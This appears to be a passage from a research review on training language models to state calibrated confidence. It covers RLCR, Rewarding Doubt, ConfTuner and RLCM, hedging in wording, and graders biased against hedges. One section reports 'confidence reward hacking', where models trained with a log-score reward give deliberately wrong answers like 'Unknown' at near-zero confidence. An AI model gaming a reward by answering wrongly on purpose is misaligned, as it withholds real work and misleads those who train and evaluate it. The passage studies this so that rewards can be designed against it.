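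Other experiments have had mixed results. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness lowered the ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but mostly because accuracy improved while confidence stayed near 1. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels improved calibration far more but accuracy less. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, reinforcement learning lowered the ECE from 0.30 to 0.24 and raised accuracy from 67% to 74%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered the ECE to 0.07 and raised accuracy to 69%.

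In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used a probe to measure the confidence of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. After correctness-only training on mathematics, the model's average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.101 to 0.130 on five mathematics benchmarks but fell on coding, logic and science questions. The rise in mathematics came from underconfidence on some of the easier problems, since the part of the error caused by confidence exceeding accuracy barely changed (0.066 before training, 0.065 after).

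Whether reinforcement learning worsens calibration depends on the model, how researchers measure its confidence, and whether the test questions resemble the training questions. A common fault is that the reward depends only on correctness, so a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence gets the same reward as one stated with 10%.

### Why the last token is almost always certain

Yaldiz and colleagues looked for the cause in the decision token, the single token that states a model's chosen label or option after it reasons. They used that token's probability as the confidence. Before any further training, they sampled 64 answers per question from each model. In 95% to nearly 100% of these answers, depending on the model and dataset, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's sampled outputs more likely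 and others less likely, so it could not favour moderately confident decisions when the models almost never produced any.

To test where the certainty comes from, they then took questions that a model had answered with near-certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different label. The decision switched to the label in the transplanted reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token again had a probability close to 1. This supports the explanation that a probability measured after reasoning mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a conclusion. It doesn't rule out that the model's activations contain better information about the original question.

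The fix in the same paper uses the usual reinforcement learning for every token except the decision token, which gets a cross-entropy loss. The target for that loss puts all the probability on the chosen label if it was right, and spreads it equally across all labels if it was wrong. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this lowered the ECE by between 0.03 and 0.08. The abstract gives the reduction as up to 9 points, but the largest drop in the results is 8.4. Accuracy stayed within about three percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning still had the lower ECE in nine of the 12 combinations.

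The choice of training targets causes some of the remaining error. Suppose there are two labels and the reasoning is right in 70% of cases. The average target for the chosen label is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probability equals the average target, so even perfect training on this loss would produce 85% confidence in decisions that are right 70% of the time.

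### Adding the Brier score to the reward

A model can also write its confidence as a separate number after the answer, which avoids the decision token altogether. Damani and colleagues train models to do this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of how the answer could be wrong, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score:

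$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{right}] - \left(q - \mathbb{1}[\text{right}]\right)^2$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\text{right}]$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer costs only 0.01, but a right one earns just 0.19.

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

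Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability, which gives $p^2$. This reward also favors the answer more likely to be right, even though the model could be calibrated with either. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. Stating 90% confidence in the better answer would reduce its expected reward from 0.36 to 0.27.

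Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They compared RLCR with several ways of adding confidence estimates to the model trained only for correctness. Two of these used a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier that reads the question and the reasoning and predicts whether the answer is right. They trained one classifier with cross-entropy loss and the other with the Brier score.

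| Trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy | Accuracy, other data | ECE | ECE, other data | AUROC | AUROC, other data | Brier | Brier, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Correctness-only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same, cross-entropy classifier | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
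| Same, Brier classifier | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Same, linear probe | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Same, answer probability | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The classifiers came close, with ECEs of 0.07 and 0.09, but they require a second large model for every answer. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR beat the better classifier only slightly on ECE (0.21 against 0.24) and by more on AUROC (0.68 against 0.58). An ECE of 0.21 is still large. A system that always states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.20.

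Damani and colleagues also trained the model on Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. In one variant of RLCR, the model first learned from 500 worked examples, each with an uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Trained on Big-Math | Accuracy | Accuracy, other data | ECE | ECE, other data | AUROC | AUROC, other data | Brier | Brier, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
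| Untrained model | 56.1% | 47.8% | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only, stated confidence | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Same, cross-entropy classifier | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Same, Brier classifier | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Same, linear probe | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
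| Same, answer probability | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 50.9% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Worked examples, then RLCR | 72.2% | 43.8% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

On mathematics, plain RLCR only matched the classifiers' ECE and ranked answers less well than they did. Adding training on worked examples closed that gap, but accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, below the untrained model's. The researchers suspect that the model lost other skills while learning from the examples.

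RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyze uncertainty. Most of the benefit on HotpotQA comes from the reward. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.34 when prompted for the same analysis, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 when told to omit it. Omitting the analysis shortened the RLCR model's average response from 249 tokens to 113, close to the correctness-only model's 92.

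The stated probabilities aren't always consistent with each other. When only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences for the different answers should add up to at most 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar data, so it could still give high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

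### When a wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. For a stated probability $q$ of being correct, it gives $\ln q$ if the answer is right and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong. But adding this score to the point for correctness gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, and it states a confidence of 0.5. Its expected reward is 0.5 for correctness plus $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for confidence, or about −0.19. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong, such as "Unknown", with 1% confidence, its reward is $\ln 0.99 = -0.01$, and the loss approaches zero as the stated confidence does. A model can always produce an answer that is certain to be wrong, so in cases like this it can get a higher reward by doing so than by giving its best answer.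 Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

The table gives the expected reward for an honest answer that states its true probability of being correct. A deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence earns about 0 under all three rewards.

| Reward | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness + log score | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.30 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier score | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 |
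| Correctness − Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

With the log score, a model earns more reward by giving up than by making an honest attempt whenever its chance of success, $p$, is below about 0.65. With a doubled Brier score, the threshold is 0.5. RLCR rewards an honest attempt more than giving up whenever the attempt has any chance of success.

Damani and colleagues had already proved that their guarantee holds for bounded scores and can fail for the log score, which has no lower limit. Tan and colleagues worked out the conditions for a wider class of rewards, including those in which the payment for correctness itself varies with confidence. Write $f(c)$ for the reward for a right answer at confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. They want $f$ to rise and $g$ to fall with confidence, the true probability to be the best confidence to state, and the expected reward under honest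 reporting to rise with $p$. Allowing for ties, a reward meets all of these requirements exactly when

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad\text{for all } c \text{ between 0 and 1, and}\quad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the values that the rewards approach as confidence falls to zero. The equation comes from setting the slope of the expected reward, $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$, to zero at $c = p$. The inequality at the end prevents hacking. Under honest reporting, a small rise in $p$ changes the expected reward at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$, so a right answer must never earn less than a wrong answer with the same confidence. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, it is enough to check this at zero confidence.

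RLCR only just passes, because at zero confidence a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one. If the Brier score has a weight of $k$, the right answer earns $1-k$, so any weight above 1 fails by making it earn less than the wrong one. The log score fails because $\ln q$ falls without limit as the confidence $q$ approaches zero. A developer can still use it by reducing its weight to about 0.19 and keeping confidence between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%.

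Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, with these rewards on several datasets. The table shows accuracy after training on their modified HotpotQA, which also has missing paragraphs, and on the hardest problems in two mathematics collections.

| Reward | HotpotQA easy | HotpotQA medium | HotpotQA hard | BigMath hard | DeepMath hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
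| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness − Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |

Without a reward for correctness, the model lost almost all of its accuracy. With the doubled Brier score, it lost 16% of its correct answers on easy HotpotQA questions and 54% on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. Some responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. Accuracy did not collapse in this way with the reduced log score.

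The incentives don't fully predict the outcomes. On BigMath, the doubled Brier score hardly affected accuracy, even on the hardest problems. On DeepMath, it wiped out accuracy at every level of difficulty, even though many of the easy problems were presumably worth attempting, since the correctness-only model got 53% of them right. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking appears in practice.

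Rewards that can't be gamed in this way still differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. RLCR penalizes both equally. If the true probability is 0.7, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues constructed some rewards that penalize overconfidence more and others that penalize underconfidence more. Their "Brier-log hybrid", which penalizes overconfidence more, gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. In the same case, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05, so a model that can't estimate its chances exactly does better by erring on the low side. Correctness-only training is at the overconfident end of this spectrum, since it doesn't penalize any stated confidence.

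The trained models mostly followed this order, becoming less overconfident as the rewards moved towards the underconfident end. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often failed to follow the answer format. A developer could use a reward towards the underconfident end where overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence, but it may reduce accuracy. On easy DeepMath problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 33% right with the hybrid and 53% with correctness-only training. The paper describes accuracies under rewards of this kind as largely similar, which is true of the other datasets but not of this one. A reward that passes the test gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly, but training can still fail.

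### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Hacking is also impossible if training never rewards a change in the answer. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the log score by itself, the kind of reward that drove accuracy to zero when Tan and colleagues trained answers and confidence together. In their method, the model first writes its answer, which the program then treats as fixed. The model adds a confidence from 0 to 10, and only those tokens earn a reward. A wrong answer at 9 out of 10 scores $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$, against −0.69 at 5 out of 10. (The program rescales the scores and caps the confidence just short of 0 and 1, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.)

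Training Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on TriviaQA lowered its ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe trained on the model's activations also had an ECE of 0.02, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.82. Three other models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, had ECEs between 0.09 and 0.15 after training, and in each case the probe was better calibrated than the trained model.

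The trained confidence had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its ECE was 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the probe and 0.45 for the untrained model. On CommonsenseQA, training didn't improve the ECE (0.29 against 0.28), but the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. After training on trivia, the model ranked its CommonsenseQA answers somewhat better, but its overall level of confidence was still wrong.

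Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, reach a similar goal without reinforcement learning. Their model writes an answer followed by "Confidence:" and a percentage. Just before the percentage, a program reads the model's probabilities for the 101 tokens from 0 to 100 and rescales them to add up to 1. With $w_i$ for the probability of token $i$, and $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

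$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

ConfTuner's loss is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its percentage from the probabilities it assigns to the 101 options, "0" to "100". Suppose the answer is wrong and the model gives "99" a probability of 0.8 and "50" a probability of 0.2. The loss is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.83, and it would fall to 0.25 if all the probability moved to "50". Li and colleagues prove that the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. In reinforcement learning, the model has to try different percentages to learn which ones earn more reward, whereas ConfTuner adjusts the probabilities of all 101 at once. It needs only one answer per question and no estimate of the correct confidence to imitate.

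Training on HotpotQA with this method improved calibration much more in some models than in others of similar size. The average expected calibration error (ECE) over five datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model, both with 8 billion parameters, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. On the HotpotQA questions themselves, the Qwen model still had an ECE of 0.42 after training.

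Since neither ConfTuner nor Rewarding Doubt rewards right answers, a developer can add them to a model that is already good enough at its task. To improve the model's reasoning as well, the developer needs a separate training stage or a combined reward such as RLCR's.

### Confidence during the reasoning

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, started from the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues. They first put a randomly chosen threshold in the prompt for each training question and rewarded the model by the rule for that threshold. This failed because the model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers are not penalized. They then had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds with equal weight,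 which gives the RLCR reward.

They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave an accuracy of 36%, an AUROC of 0.79 and a calibration error of 0.56, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE. The new reward raised accuracy to 40% and AUROC to 0.90, and reduced the calibration error to 0.18. The PPO training algorithm also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. When right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, that prediction is a probability of being right. Using it as the confidence gave an even lower calibration error of 0.06.

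Wu and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA and concluded that calibration carries over to fields where the model lacks knowledge. The evidence for this is weak. The model did get better at ranking its answers, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, but it answered only 6% of the questions correctly, which suggests that it stated about 50% confidence on average. The critic transferred less well, with a calibration error of 0.67.

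A single confidence for a long solution also doesn't show which step is doubtful. Wu and colleagues had the model give a confidence for every step, but they knew only whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the steps' confidences into one number for training. Multiplying them works badly for the individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution, which may be about right for a wrong solution even though every step looks fairly safe. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model has to give at least one step 11% to get the same result, and so has to identify a weak step. With GPT-5 judging the steps, the AUROC was 0.79 for the lowest-confidence version, 0.74 for the product and 0.62 before training. The calibration error for the steps was still 0.26 at best.

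Reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM), a method from Wang and colleagues, instead measures confidence while the model is still reasoning. During training, a program cuts the reasoning off at several points and has the model answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of right answers shows how promising the reasoning was up to that point. A small probe reads the model's activations at the same points and predicts that share. The model's reward is 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a bonus. The bonus is one tenth of the difference between the probe's average confidence at good points, where at least half of the forced answers were right, and its average confidence at bad points. If the probe gives 0.5 and 0.6 at two bad points and 0.8 at a good one, the difference is 0.25 and the bonus is 0.025.

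This difference is largest when the probe outputs 0 at every bad point and 1 at every good one, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. The probe's own cross-entropy loss keeps its outputs close to the actual frequencies. The bonus pushes the model towards activations that let the probe tell promising reasoning from unpromising.

Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM had an average ECE of 0.091 and an accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 0.130 and 62.1% for correctness-only training. RLCR was worst on both measures, at 0.189 and 61.0%. It was the best calibrated of the three on the easiest benchmark but very overconfident on harder ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, RLCR's accuracy was 17%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so something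 other than poor calibration must have gone wrong.

These results count against RLCR as a general remedy, but the comparison is uneven because Wang and colleagues scored RLCR on its written confidence and the other two methods on a probe. Their ablation is fairer because every variant uses the same probe and gives the calibration term the same weight. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, a Brier penalty on the final confidence alone gave an ECE of 0.224. Applying the penalty at intermediate points as well reduced the ECE to 0.064, and then replacing the penalty with the margin reduced it only slightly further, to 0.061. On two other benchmarks the margin helped more, but the intermediate measurements still accounted for most of the gain. These measurements make training take more compute, because the model has to produce several extra answers at every intermediate point.

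### What remains untested

The table compares the methods that train confidence as a separate quantity.

| Method | Source of the confidence | Training score | Rewards right answers? | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Number written after the answer | Brier | Yes | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Rewarding Doubt | Number written after the answer | Log | No | Three families, 3B to 9B |
| ConfTuner | Number written after the answer | Brier over all percentages | No | Three families, 7B to 8B |
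| Behaviourally calibrated RL | Written number or PPO critic | Brier or capped log | Yes | Qwen3-4B |
| RLCM | Probe on activations | Margin between good and bad points | Yes | Qwen-7B (reasoning) |

All of these models are small and open, and much larger ones may behave differently, though Li and colleagues report that ConfTuner can also calibrate GPT-4o's answers. Wu and colleagues asked several large models from 2025 to state their confidence on BeyondAIME and found calibration errors of 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It isn't clear from this comparison which part of the models' training is responsible for the difference.

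Nearly all the training questions also had short answers that a program could check against a key. If the check is imperfect, the model learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer, even when the grader is wrong. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as right only if it matched the key word for word, so a model that writes "the United States" where the key has "USA" learns to lower its confidence in a correct answer. Tan and colleagues list such grading errors as a limitation, along with the restriction to answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong. Legal advice or a summary of a patient's history may be right in most respects and wrong in one that matters, so a single probability of being right has no clear meaning for such answers.

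## Expressing doubt in words

Chatbot users usually read sentences rather than probabilities. A program whose confidence is calibrated could pick the wording from a list, for example "almost certainly" above 0.95, "probably" from 0.6 to 0.95 and "possibly" below that. The list loses detail, since 0.61 and 0.94 both become "probably". It also works only if readers take each phrase to mean roughly the same probability as the program does.

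Readers often disagree about what a word like "probably" means. One may take it to mean 60% and another 85%. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, cite evidence that expert panels and the public differ substantially in how they interpret such words. Interpretation can also depend on the rest of the sentence. In "The medication is possibly effective", a reader's view of how often medicines work may affect what "possibly" conveys. Readers can also confuse how sure a speaker is with how large a risk is. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a Group 1 carcinogen. The classification concerns whether processed meat can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. It caused widespread alarm, largely because the agency had not made this distinction clear.

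Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent a phrase as a distribution over the probabilities that readers might take from it. They use the Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean $\mu$ is the average reading, and its concentration $\kappa$ is higher when readers agree more closely:

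$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \kappa = \alpha+\beta = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{v}-1$$

where $v$ is the variance of the readings. Suppose five readers take a phrase to mean 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The mean is 0.7, the variance is 0.025 and the concentration is 7.4. If they read another phrase as 66%, 68%, 70%, 72% and 74%, the mean is still 0.7 but the concentration is 209. Either phrase would suit an answer with a 70% chance of being right, but the first would mislead more of its readers.

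### Hedges that models produce unprompted

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how well models' ordinary hedges track their errors. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that lacked a key name or detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did not ask the models to state their confidence. Two raters split the answers, with some overlap to check their agreement. They marked each answer as right, wrong or an abstention, and coded its wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified or assertive ("definitely").

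The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. If a hedge is the only signal, those two rates give an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2 = 0.57, and the three-level coding gave 0.56. About 44% of the attempted answers were wrong. A user who ignored every hedged answer would lose about 17% of the answers, and 40% of the rest would still be wrong.

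The models had an obvious reason for doubt when a question was incomplete. They asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of these cases. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or said which person or thing the model had assumed.

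The 75.3% figure depends on how the raters coded the answers. "Qualified" was the default for a plain statement, but it also included weak hedges such as "likely" and "generally". The raters agreed only moderately at first and had to code the wording again. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were assertive, so the usual fault was a missing hedge rather than an emphatic claim. The models were also instructed to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. The deliberately incomplete questions did not inflate the 75.3% figure, since 77.7% of the wrong answers to complete questions also had no hedge.

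### Whether a phrase has a stable meaning

A model's hedges could still be useful if it used each one consistently, even if not in the way people do. If it always wrote "perhaps" at about 80% confidence, a developer could translate the word for users. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. They told the models to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence when unsure. They estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence by sampling more responses to the same question and taking the share that did not contradict the sentence. Averaging these estimates over all of a model's sentences with "I think" on a dataset gives the confidence it attaches to that phrase there.

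These averages predicted internal confidence fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. On other datasets the error was 0.12 to 0.29. The averages also varied little from phrase to phrase, with a standard deviation within a dataset of only 8% to 29% of the mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the smallest errors across datasets, 0.12, but its standard deviation was also only 8% of the mean, and it is easier to keep the error small when nearly every phrase corresponds to the same confidence.

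Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order on different datasets, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried a prompt telling four of the models that they had good access to their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this prompt brings hedges closer to human usage, but here it made the phrases' averages even more alike.

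The difficulty could lie in estimating confidence or in finding words for it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested only the choice of words, by giving nine models the probabilities. Each prompt contained 100 probabilities, supposedly from a forecasting program, for an event such as a flood. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. GPT-5.4 used the likelihood phrases almost perfectly in order, scoring 0.96 out of 1, and its choices differed from published expert ranges by only 0.08 on average. The other models, most of them small, were off by 0.24 to 0.41. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood.

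No model scored above 0.40 at describing the certainty of the forecast, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". This part of the test was harsh because the score penalized models for leaving phrases unused. Even the most scattered sets of probabilities had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so a speaker could reasonably call nearly all of them fairly certain. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the variance was used as the measure.

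### Rewriting an answer to match its confidence

If a strong model can put a given likelihood into words, a developer can estimate the confidence separately and have a model adjust the wording to match. Yeh and colleagues do this with retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration (RALC).

The researchers first build a phrasebook of expressions, supplied by language models, that range from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". Another model, gpt-oss-20b, works each expression into 20 sentences whose truth nobody can check, such as "It rains tomorrow". Three small language models then each rate every sentence three times for how confident it sounds. The researchers fit a Beta distribution to each expression's ratings, which number up to 180.

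Suppose a model gives 20 answers to a new question, and 14 of them name 1912 as the year of a treaty. RALC keeps one of the 14 and represents the confidence in that answer as a Beta distribution with $\alpha = 14$ and $\beta = 6$, which has a mean of 0.7. Logistic recalibration, fitted on questions with known answers, then corrects the mean. If answers with this much agreement are right only half the time, the mean becomes 0.5. The concentration, $\alpha + \beta$, stays at 20, so both parameters become 10.

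Next, the program finds the 30 expressions with the closest means. From these it selects the five whose distributions have the smallest Wasserstein distance to the target. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Finally, gpt-oss-20b rewrites the answer to match these expressions without changing its content. For example, it might change "The treaty dates from 1912" to "The treaty may date from 1912".

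Matching the means makes sense, but matching the spread is harder to justify. The phrasebook's concentration reflects how closely the ratings agree, while the target's is the number of answers sampled, which is 20 for every question.

The table averages the results over five open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The ECE shown is a version adapted to distributions.

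| Test set | ECE, plain answer | ECE, told to hedge | ECE, RALC | AUROC, plain answer | AUROC, told to hedge | AUROC, RALC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Telling the models to hedge when uncertain barely helped, while RALC roughly halved the ECE. The phrasebook contributed to this, since the rewriting model's wording followed the target distribution less closely when it received only the distribution's parameters. But RALC's hedges separate right answers from wrong ones only modestly. The agreement among samples had an AUROC of about 0.65 on each test set, and rewriting can't add information that the estimate lacks. A more cautious tone throughout could account for much of the improvement in ECE.

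The three small models that rated the phrasebook also judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded, which favours the method. No person rated these answers. The models' ratings correlated at 0.85 with human ratings on a separate benchmark, but their instructions already contained reference values from the researchers who built that benchmark.

Yeh and colleagues also report reductions of up to 66% in Faithfulness Divergence, their own measure of how much the truth would surprise readers. They note that the measure isn't a proper scoring rule. When readers closely agree that the wording conveys a confidence of $\mu$, the penalty is about $\mu/(2(1-\mu))$ for a wrong answer and $(1-\mu)/(2\mu)$ for a right one. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.50 if the wording conveys 80%, but only 0.40 if it conveys 67%. A lower value can therefore reflect too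 much hedging.

A developer can instead fine-tune a model so that its own wording matches its internal confidence, which researchers call faithful wording. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe one such method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which improved the match between hedges and confidence. Eikema and colleagues proposed it in 2025 after finding that models hedge inconsistently. A model tuned this way can hedge in its first draft, without 20 samples and a rewrite for every question. However, faithful wording does not correct confidence that is too high. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample, it is faithful when it gives that answer without a hedge. RALC's recalibration step would lower the model's confidence if such unanimous answers were often wrong. For longer texts, Band and colleagues proposed a different target in 2024. They consider wording calibrated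 if readers can use it to make calibrated predictions of their own.

### Graders that mark doubt down

Training can also push models away from hedging. Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model, trained on preferences between replies, scores each new reply. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on questions from four benchmarks. The models scored each answer in two versions, "The answer is ..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...".

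A good grader should score a right answer higher when it is unhedged, as the Brier score does, and a wrong answer higher when it is hedged. All five reward models instead scored wrong answers higher when they were unhedged. If hedging lowers the reward for both right and wrong answers, a model gets the most reward by never hedging, however likely it is to be wrong. When only the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Researchers now routinely test for this bias. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, includes a preference for assertive language among the reward-model biases it evaluates.

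Language models that grade answers can have a similar bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers at Seoul National University and elsewhere used GPT-4o to add expressions of certainty or doubt to answers that people had already marked right or wrong. Five models then judged each version against a reference answer. The table gives the share of GPT-4's right answers that each judge accepted.

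| Judge | Plain | With added certainty | With added doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

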